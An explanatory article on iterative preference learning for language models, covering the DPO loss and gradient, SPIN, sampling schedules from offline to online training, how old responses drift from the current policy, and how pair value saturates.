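# Stale and fresh training pairs in iterative preference learning: how often a model's responses should be resampled

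## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and its gradient

Preference learning is a late stage in training large language models. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects two answers to each of many requests, marks the better one, and trains the model to favour the better answers. Often the model itself wrote both answers earlier in its training. As training changes the model, the answers in the dataset gradually stop resembling the ones it would give now. The developer can keep using the old answers or collect new ones, which takes more computing time and another round of marking. Researchers have measured how much new answers help, and their results do not all agree.

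*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, the training method used in much of this research. DPO learns from preference pairs and needs no new answers once training has begun. Its loss is a single formula, which shows why old answers remain usable and why they might lose their value.

### One prompt and two responses

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a preference pair with two responses to a question about recommended places to visit in Paris. One suggests Notre-Dame and begins to describe the cathedral. The other advises against visiting Paris and proposes a trip to the French countryside. A single language model can produce both because it picks its words partly at random.

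Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. A policy is a probability distribution over responses, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes the response y when given the prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers use its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat means that a response has become about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers can also compute the policy's probability for text the model didn't write, such as a paragraph from a guidebook.

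Before it is trained on comparisons, the model usually goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce good example responses. The developer then keeps two copies of the fine-tuned model. Further training updates the policy, while the *reference model*'s parameters stay frozen as a record of where the policy started.

A *judge* also has to decide that the Notre-Dame answer is better. The judge may be a person, another language model, a program that checks answers, or a reward model. Guo and colleagues used a large language model, PaLM 2-L, and averaged its scores over both orders of presentation, because such judges can favour a response for its position. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used different judges for different tasks. For everyday requests, a reward model scored the responses, and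 the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. The researchers then drew one correct and one incorrect response at random, and skipped any problem where the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. Either way, the result is a prompt x with a *chosen* response y_c and a *rejected* response y_r.

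A *reward model* is a separate network that has learned from many comparisons to give each response a score, r(x, y). The usual recipe for training one, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If the Notre-Dame answer scores one point higher, it gives 73%.

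### High reward, but close to the starting point

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy that earns high scores without straying far from the reference model. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's responses. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of log π minus log π_ref over the policy's responses, and it equals zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

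Rafailov and colleagues give two practical reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from that text can get high scores for poor responses. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy might keep repeating one high-scoring answer.

The older way to optimize this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each iteration, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Both terms of the objective are averages over the current policy's responses, so sampling has to continue throughout training.

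DPO uses a known solution to the same problem: the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. This scaled log-ratio can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer no longer needs a separate reward model to train on the pairs, though one may still have served as the judge.

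### The loss

Training with DPO means lowering this quantity, averaged over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]$$

The log-ratio for each response, chosen or rejected, is the number of nats by which the policy has raised its log-probability above that under the frozen reference model. Dividing by the reference model's probability corrects for how likely each response was at the start, so a long or unusual response is not penalised for having been improbable. The *margin*, m, is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, multiplied by β to convert nats into units of reward. The sigmoid turns the margin into the policy's implied probability that a judge would prefer y_c. The loss is the negative logarithm of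 this probability, so it grows as the probability falls further below one. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can improve even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice both responses often become less likely during DPO, with the rejected one falling faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which the loss does not measure directly.

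### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's parameters θ shows what one training step does. With ℓ_c and ℓ_r standing for the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, the gradient for a single pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_c - \nabla_\theta \ell_r\big]$$

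Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) scales this update. It lies between one half and one when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, which makes the margin m negative, and is close to zero when the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make a model's text degenerate.

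At β = 0.1 the numbers run as follows.

| Difference of the log-ratios (nats) | Margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

A pair at 50 nats therefore carries about one seventy-fifth of its initial weight. Fifty nats is an enormous change in the odds between two whole responses, but spread evenly over two responses of a hundred tokens each, it is only a quarter of a nat per token. Ordinary training can produce this change by raising the probability of each chosen token by about 28% and cutting that of each rejected token by about 22%.

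The weight never reaches zero. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) models repeated training on a correctly labelled pair as a differential equation and finds that the log-ratio difference grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of training time. In that solution, with β = 0.1, the difference takes about 35 times as long to grow from 40 to 50 nats as from 0 to 10. If judges sometimes label the same kind of pair the other way, the opposing gradients balance and the difference settles at a finite value.

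This picture is idealised because a pair's weight does not alone determine the size of a step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that a step also changes the margin in proportion to the squared length of the margin's own gradient, so the margins of two pairs with equal weight can move by different amounts. A step on one pair can also shift the margins of others, so a pair can lose weight before the policy has trained on it if training on similar pairs has already raised its margin.

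*ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses a closely related loss and finds that a larger β makes the weight fall more sharply for pairs in the right order and strengthens the updates on pairs in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for their summarisation task. At that setting, a difference of 10 nats reduces the weight to 0.007.

### Why the pairs can come from anywhere

The DPO loss on a pair depends on four numbers: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. Both models assign a probability to any text, and the formula has no term for who wrote the responses or when. Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO does not rely on how the samples are generated. Guo and colleagues point out that in RLHF the policy's parameters enter through the sampling of responses, whereas in DPO on a fixed dataset they enter only through the loss. In that setting, the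 developer can compute the exact gradient without sampling anything.

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO so that developers could train on public preference datasets, and they used such datasets for two of their three main tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences that another team had gathered on the output of a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, with responses written by an unknown model. Because no matching SFT model was available, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the text in the data. DPO still worked with pairs from other models. Its summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

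Training on fixed pairs also takes fewer computing resources. As Lambert points out, a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them, and keep the reference model out of memory during training. Developers now often mix responses from different sources in one fixed dataset. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes a dataset built from about a million conversations. The developers sampled five responses to each from the SFT model and pooled these with the responses already in the source datasets. When responses tied, they favoured the model's own, to reduce the mismatch between the training text and what the model writes.

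A preference pair is not necessarily useful just because the DPO loss can be computed on it. DPO solves the KL-penalised objective only to the extent that the dataset captures it, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the loss raises expected reward. A policy can become very good at ranking old responses without getting better at generating new ones.

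### The argument for fresh responses

The case for resampling during training has four premises.

1. The policy's responses change as training proceeds.
2. Pairs made from its old responses then give it weaker or misdirected updates.
3. Those poorer updates lower the quality of the final model.
4. Sampling fresh responses from the current policy is what repairs the loss of quality.

Guo and colleagues give the most complete version of the argument. They separate an initial mismatch, which arises when another model wrote the dataset, from a gradual one, which grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Fine-tuning on the dataset beforehand can reduce the initial mismatch but not the gradual one. Training is meant to change the policy's responses, but how far they change, and whether it matters, is less obvious.

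The gradient only partly supports the claim about weaker updates, because a pair's weight depends on its margin, not its age. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, regardless of who wrote it or when. An old pair that the policy has not yet learned can keep that weight for a long time. If the developer replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, as some training recipes do, all margins return to zero and even the oldest pairs return to a weight of one half. A small weight may also mean only that the policy has already learned the pair.

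Misdirection would be the more serious fault. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes it to a mismatch between training and deployment. The policy learns from text that the reference model generated, but in deployment it must act on its own text. DPO and similar methods restrain the policy less well the further it moves from the reference model.

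Guo and colleagues found evidence that quality suffers when they tracked the summaries of two models during training. DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply at around step 3,500 with a fixed dataset, but kept rising when responses were fresh at every step, overtaking the fixed-data version after about step 4,000. However, people had labelled the fixed pairs, while a language model labelled the fresh ones, so the change of judge could explain part of the better result.

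The most open of these questions is whether fresh sampling is the necessary repair. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) held the prompts, chosen responses and training budget fixed and varied only the source of the rejected responses. For models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, training on failures sampled from the policy about to enter DPO worked less well than training on failures from smaller, frozen models. They did not resample during training, so the experiment does not directly test refreshing, but it counts against the assumption that a model learns most from its own latest mistakes.

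## Sampling schedules, from one fixed dataset to fresh responses at every step

A developer who wants the pairs to reflect the current policy must decide when to sample new responses. The options range from never resampling to resampling before every update. An *update* is one change to the policy's parameters, computed from one mini-batch of pairs.

### The schedules step by step

All the schedules combine the same four steps.

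1. Copy the policy's current parameters into the *sampling model*, the version that writes the responses.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt.
3. Have the judge pick a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt.
4. Train the policy on the pairs for some number of updates.

In *offline training*, the developer does the first three steps once for every prompt in the dataset, then trains until the run ends. With a public dataset, the developer can skip even the sampling.

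In *batch sampling*, often called iterative training, the developer also builds the whole dataset before training starts. After one or more passes over the pairs, the developer returns to step 1 with the newly trained model and builds another dataset.

*Semi-online training* goes back to step 1 after a fixed number of updates, usually long before a large dataset runs out. Each time, the sampling model generates responses only for the prompts that the policy will train on before the next round of sampling.

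*Online training* samples new responses after every update. The current policy answers one mini-batch of prompts, the judge labels the responses, the policy takes one step, and the new policy answers the next mini-batch.

In these four schedules, training waits for generation to finish. *Asynchronous training* runs the two at once on separate processors. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, used a simple version:

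1. The starting model writes a first batch of responses.
2. One group of processors trains the policy on the latest finished batch. Meanwhile, another group uses a copy of the policy from before that update to write the next batch.
3. When both groups have finished, they exchange new responses for new parameters and repeat step 2.

Once this loop is running, the processors spend less time idle, but each update uses responses from the policy as it was one update earlier.

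### Self-play fine-tuning

Batch sampling can keep the chosen response in each pair fixed and replace only the rejected one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this, called SPIN. SPIN starts with a supervised fine-tuning dataset of prompts and good answers, and a model already trained on that dataset. In each iteration, the current model writes a response to every prompt, then trains on pairs in which the dataset's answer is always the chosen response and the model's is the rejected one. The updated model writes the rejected responses for the next iteration.

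No judge compares the two responses. The method requires only that the dataset's answers differ as a whole from the model's, not that each one be better. The fixed answers in the experiments came from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data.

In one of their examples, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about current knowledge and names buses as the traditional favourite. The starting model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which it had probably made up. After one iteration, it described the city's transport in general terms without figures. A rejected response sampled at that point would be much closer to the chosen one.

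With y_h for the dataset's answer and π_t for the model at the start of iteration t, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_t\mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad y_t\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)$$

This is the DPO loss, with π_t both generating the rejected response y_t and serving as the reference model. Each new iteration therefore resets the weights of all pairs, including any left over from the previous iteration.

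If training found the exact minimum of this loss, and the model could represent the result, the next model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p_data is the distribution of the dataset's answers. The process stops changing the model once the two distributions match, so the dataset sets a ceiling on what SPIN can teach. The exponent controls the size of each move. At β = 1 a perfect optimiser would reach the data distribution in one iteration. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10 and the ideal solution overshoots, although real training stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their work and raised β to 5 for the last iteration, when the model was close to convergence.

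The experiments started from a model with 7 billion parameters and sampled responses to 50,000 prompts. Each later iteration added the previous iteration's pairs to the new ones, for a total of 100,000 pairs. Each iteration made two passes over its data. The table gives the average score on six standard benchmarks, the individual scores on two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten.

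| Model | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| After 1 iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| After 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| After 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| After 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | not reported |

More than half of the improvement in the average came from the first iteration, before any resampling. After that iteration, the model already matched one that other developers had trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. Another pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, lowered the average to 57.23, so the model had little left to learn from the good answers alone.

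Chen and colleagues tested whether the later iterations were necessary by extending the first one to five passes. The score levelled off after the second pass and never reached that of the second iteration. They concluded that resampling was essential. However, the second iteration also had a new reference model and twice as many pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from fresh rejected responses.

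Other iterative methods resample both the chosen and the rejected responses. In iterative DPO, the latest model writes several responses to each prompt, and a judge selects the chosen and rejected ones. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) then made the model the judge of its own responses. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting loop, in which model M_t writes and labels the candidates, then trains on them with DPO to become M_{t+1}. The chosen responses, rejected responses and judge all change between iterations, so an improvement could come from any of the three.

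### One setting under three names

Several research teams have varied how often they resample, but they describe the setting differently. Lanchantin and colleagues count the updates between two refreshes of the sampling model and call this number s, the *sync interval*. Noukhovitch and colleagues generate N mini-batches at a time and make one update on each before generating more. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, divide a run of T updates into F annotation phases and collect new pairs at the start of each phase. These are the same setting, because

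$$s = N = \frac{T}{F}$$

| | Sync interval s | Mini-batches per round N | Annotation phases F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Lanchantin and colleagues | Noukhovitch and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| Fresh responses at every update | s = 1 | N = 1 | F = T |
| One fixed dataset | s = ∞ | N = T | F = 1 |
| A higher value means | older responses | older responses | fresher responses |

The conversion matters when comparing results. Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation runs had 256 updates, so even their most extreme setting, N = 64, had four rounds of sampling. Xu and colleagues' summarisation runs had 625 updates. With F = 2, they refreshed the data only once, after about 312 updates, so their responses became almost five times as old as those at N = 64.

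Other papers use different terms. In *Humanline* (2025), a *round* is 1,024 prompts, or 32 updates. Reinforcement-learning researchers often divide each generated batch into mini-batches and make one update on each. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls the number of updates per batch k.

Whether semi-online training differs from batch sampling depends on the size of the dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 everyday requests, and one pass through them took 32 updates. At s = 32, their semi-online method would have been batch sampling with one pass per iteration. Their mathematics task had a far larger pool of problems, so s = 100 still covered only a small part of the data.

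Changing the interval can also change the reference model. Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the reference model with the sampling model at every refresh, and Humanline's online DPO does the same at the start of each round. Noukhovitch and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference throughout. Lanchantin and colleagues held the reference fixed in some runs and updated it with the sampling model in others. When both models change together, a better result at a shorter interval doesn't by itself show that fresher responses caused the improvement.

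### How old the responses are

The *sample age* of a response is the number of updates the policy has received since the response was sampled. Within one sync interval, the first update uses responses of age 0, the next uses responses of age 1, and the last uses responses of age s − 1. If every update uses the same number of pairs, the mean age is

$$\frac{0+1+\dots+(s-1)}{s}=\frac{s-1}{2}$$

If the developer resamples responses every s updates, their mean age is 0 updates for s = 1, 4.5 for s = 10, and 49.5 for s = 100. A single pass over 64,000 prompts in mini-batches of 64 takes 1,000 updates. If the developer samples all the responses beforehand, their mean age is 499.5 updates, and the last mini-batch is 999 updates old. A second pass over the same pairs doubles the interval to 2,000 updates and raises the mean age to 999.5.

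By the same arithmetic, the average training pair in SPIN is three times as old in the second iteration as in the first, even though the developers refresh the data in between. With mini-batches of 64 pairs, two passes over the first iteration's 50,000 pairs take about 1,560 updates, so the mean age is about 780 updates. The second iteration combines those pairs with 50,000 new ones and takes 3,125 updates. The new pairs have a mean age of about 1,560 updates. The reused pairs are already about 1,560 updates old when the iteration starts, so their mean age is about 3,120. The mean across all 100,000 pairs is therefore about 2,340 updates.

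In Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous loop, the age is always 1, which is also the mean age at s = 3. If the loop generated N mini-batches at a time while training on the previous N, ages would range from N to 2N − 1.

Larger asynchronous systems produce responses of many ages. *DORA* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system that numbers the policy's versions and limits how far behind a response's version may be. A single response can also contain text from several versions, so its tokens can differ in age. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), the processors generating responses receive new parameters partway through multi-turn tasks, so a newer policy may write the later turns. *Magistral* (2025) estimates how many versions contribute to a typical response by dividing the number of responses in progress by the number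 collected before each refresh. With 4,096 in progress and a batch of 1,024, the estimate is about four versions.

### Why developers still sample in batches

People can't label pairs fast enough to keep up with online training. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiment with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, the system took 21 seconds to generate a batch and 33 seconds to train on it. Human judges would have to finish a batch of comparisons about once a minute, or the processors would sit idle. Xu and colleagues call labelling at every step practically infeasible with hired annotators, and used a reward model in place of people in their experiments. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Guo and colleagues used a language model as judge because human feedback was prohibitively expensive.

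Developers who use human labels therefore collect them in rounds. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes six rounds, each with these main steps:

1. Annotators hold conversations with several recent models. At each turn they compare two responses, written by two different models, and rate how strongly they prefer one.
2. The developers train a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
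3. The latest model writes many responses to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and the reward model picks the best. The developers fine-tune the pre-trained model on these and other examples.
4. They run DPO on the fine-tuned model, using mainly the newest comparisons.

Meta trained the reward model in step 2 on comparisons from every round, but trained the policy in step 4 mostly on the latest ones, because these were closer to what it was likely to generate. Annotators also wrote more complex prompts as the models improved, so each new round changed the prompts as well as the responses.

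Responses are still generated in batches even when a program judges them, because generation and training need different software. Training software has to split a large model across many processors and store the extra numbers that the optimiser needs. Generation software produces tokens for many prompts at once and reuses earlier computations. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared a popular library of each kind on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the generation library, vLLM, generated responses 12 times as fast as the training library.

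A developer who wants online training can generate with the slow library or leave two sets of processors idle in turn. Both kinds of software can be combined on the same processors, but this uses memory and needs continual maintenance. Noukhovitch and colleagues give the example of NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner, whose developers spent a month and a half adapting it to a new version of NVIDIA's own generation software, only for the next version to come out the same week they finished.

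Each refresh also requires copying the policy's parameters from the training processors to the ones that generate responses. A longer interval means fewer copies, and Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the sampling model can answer all the prompts in an interval in parallel. Longer intervals help more when responses are long. According to Lambert, reasoning models may write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and one slow answer can delay a whole batch. Longer intervals would also make it easier to spread a training run over several data centres.

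Batch sampling also helps other researchers, because each iteration produces a finished dataset. Chen and colleagues published the pairs from all four SPIN iterations so others could repeat the training without generating responses. They recommend generating responses in chunks of about 800 prompts, because long generation jobs may crash.

### Age, distance and lost value

The terms *online* and *on-policy* are easy to confuse. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that "online" in reinforcement learning usually means that new data keep arriving during training. They use "on-policy" to mean that the current model wrote the responses. Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction and treat on-policy training as a special case of online training. For example, semi-online training at s = 10 receives new data throughout, but only one update in ten uses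 responses from exactly the current policy.

How far off-policy a response is depends on the distance between the model that sampled it and the current policy, which researchers can measure with the KL divergence. Sample age doesn't determine this distance, and the distance doesn't determine how much the model can still learn from a pair. A developer sets the age directly through the schedule, but can only estimate a pair's value by training on it, or on similar pairs, and testing the result.

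A response can be old without being far off-policy. If the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, is tiny, the policy may hardly change in 1,000 updates, and a response with an age of 1,000 would still be typical of what the policy writes. In SPIN, Chen and colleagues cut the peak learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two iterations, so the same age would usually mean less change there than in the first two. Ages from different experiments are therefore hard to compare, and differences in mini-batch size make the comparison harder. Xu and colleagues used 16 prompts per update for summarisation, while Noukhovitch and colleagues used 512 samples.

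A new response can be far off-policy if another model wrote it or a person edited it. The Llama 3 annotators compared responses from models with different training data and methods, and they sometimes edited the better response by hand. In Meta's procedure, the policy that enters DPO is a newly fine-tuned copy of the pre-trained model, not a direct continuation of the models that wrote the pairs, so it makes little sense to measure a pair's age by the number of updates since it was sampled. These pairs may still be useful, as Cai and colleagues' results with smaller models suggest.

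A completely fresh pair can also be useless for training. If the current policy writes two equally good answers and the judge has to choose one, both answers have an age of zero and come from exactly the right distribution, but the label is random. At a margin of zero, the opposing updates cancel out over many such pairs. A pair like this isn't stale, because it was never useful, and resampling helps only if the new responses differ in quality. Meta's developers discarded comparisons in which the annotators saw only a slight or marginal difference.

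## How rejected responses drift from the current model, and what this does to an update

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so it is hard to see directly how an old pair becomes stale during training. The process is easy to calculate for a policy with only four responses.

### Four responses to one prompt

In a simple example, a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, so better responses are less likely. The policy is improved by multiplying each probability by exp(k × reward) and rescaling the results to sum to one. This gives the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective with penalty weight β = 1/k, so raising k shows how the optimal policy changes as the penalty weakens.

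| | Start (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 3) | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Probability of B (reward 2) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Probability of C (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.041 |
| Probability of D (reward 0) | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Average reward | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.69 |
| Share of A–B pairs | 4% | 27% | 30% |
| Share of C–D pairs | 24% | 3% | 0.06% |
| Same response drawn twice | 30% | 32% | 60% |

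The chance that two independent draws give A and B, in either order, is twice the product of their probabilities, which is 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4% at the start and 2 × 0.749 × 0.203 = 30% at k = 2. A developer who samples once at the start gets six C–D pairs for every A–B pair. Fresh sampling at k = 2 would give about 500 A–B pairs for every C–D pair, so the fixed dataset mostly compares responses that the policy now rarely produces.

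Fresh sampling also becomes less efficient. At k = 2, six in ten sampled pairs contain the same response twice, so the judge has nothing to compare.

Responses of the same age can also drift by different amounts. B has a probability of 0.20 at the start and again at k = 2, so an A–B pair from the original dataset is still a good match for the improved policy. The problem with the original dataset is that it contains so few of these pairs.

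### Measuring drift in a real model

The cheapest measure is the log-probability of the stored rejected response under the current policy. It needs one pass through the model and no sampling. For D it falls from −0.92 nats to −2.46 at k = 1 and −4.90 at k = 2. Long responses have lower log-probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often average over the |y| tokens and convert back to a probability:

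$$q(x,y)=\exp\!\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives this formula when describing WPO, an earlier method that uses it to weight each pair. *WPO* (2024) argues that DPO's loss treats two pairs alike even when the current policy would often generate one and almost never the other.

KL divergence measures how far the whole policy has moved. In the example, the divergence of the improved policy from the starting one is 0.54 nats at k = 1 and 1.40 at k = 2. Estimating it for a real model requires samples from the current policy. This single figure can't show that D has almost disappeared while B is as common as before. A larger divergence also doesn't imply that the policy has improved. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes offline training on responses from a strong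 policy, already trained online for 4,000 steps, in which performance barely rose as the KL divergence grew.

A third measure is the quality gap, the average reward of the policy's current responses minus the reward of the stored rejected response. For D it grows from 1.00 to 2.69. In practice, measuring it requires sampling new responses and scoring them with a judge, which is most of the work of refreshing the data.

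*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of these measurements before and after DPO on mathematics problems. In one run, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, giving 5,826 pairs. Other runs replaced the chosen answer with the dataset's own solution, the rejected answer with one from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, or both. The table shows average log-probabilities per token for a policy with 33 billion parameters and the percentage of test answers that earned full marks, which was 44.5 before training.

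| Source of chosen / rejected response | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy / policy | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset / policy | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Policy / Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset / Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 46.6% |

When both responses in a pair came from the policy, a single pass of DPO changed the rejected response's log-probability by less than one nat over 200 tokens. Rejected responses from Qwen, paired with the policy's own good answers, fell in log-probability by about 63 nats over the same length. A single pass can therefore make an already unlikely response much less likely while barely changing the log-probability of a typical one.

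Yan and colleagues attribute the better result in the first row to this slow decline, but the other rows don't fit that explanation. The second and fourth rows had nearly equal declines but scored 2.4 points apart, and the third had the steepest decline but not the lowest score. A 13-billion-parameter model also did best with the first kind of pair, but pairs in which both responses were borrowed lowered its score from 32.2% to 26.8%. No run resampled responses during training, so the comparison is about the responses' source, not their age.

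### Saturation

Once DPO has thoroughly learned a pair, the pair's weight σ(−m) is so small that it barely changes the policy. This is *saturation*.

The four-response policy shows that saturation and drift are separate effects. At k = 2, the log-ratio difference for a C–D pair is 2 nats, because C's reward is one point higher than D's and each point of reward adds k nats. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.45, down from 0.5 at the start. C–D pairs are now 400 times rarer in fresh samples, but the old ones have lost only a tenth of their weight. A newly sampled A–B pair also has a one-point reward gap, so its weight is 0.45 too. At β = 1, the weight is lower, at 0.12, but it is still the same for both pairs.

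Unlike this ideal path, real training widens the gap more reliably on the pairs it sees than on others, so a newly sampled pair often has a higher weight than one the policy has trained on several times. The weight is higher because the policy hasn't trained on the pair yet, so an unused old pair could have a higher weight too.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, tracked how the value of fixed pairs changes during training. They gave each pair a score that rises with the strength of its correction and falls with the local curvature of the loss, which indicates how sensitive the update is to small changes. With p = σ(m), the probability the policy gives to the correct ordering, the score is

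$$U=\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)+\epsilon}\;\approx\;\frac{1-p}{p}=e^{-m}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A pair at a margin of zero scores about 1. One that the policy has thoroughly learned, at a margin of 5, scores 0.007, and one that it confidently ranks the wrong way, at a margin of −2, scores about 7.4.

Wu and colleagues computed the score for 4,134 pairs of mathematics solutions at steps 50, 150 and 250 of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between early and late scores was below 0.5, so the ranking near the start was a poor guide to the ranking at the end. At their batch size of 16, step 250 falls just before the end of the first pass through the whole set, so the ranking can change considerably before the policy trains on any pair twice. The score depends only on the margin, and pairs with larger margins get lower scores. The measurement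 therefore shows that margins shift unevenly during training, but leaves open whether the policy learns more from high-scoring pairs.

Wu and colleagues test this second point with SAGE, a method that takes the dataset in portions, moving from easier pairs to harder ones. It scores each portion with the current policy, trains only on the best-scoring pairs and generates no new responses. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 37.3% across five runs, compared with 36.1% for training on the whole dataset. Removing the scoring step lowered scores by 0.9 to 3.3 points on the four benchmarks they checked.

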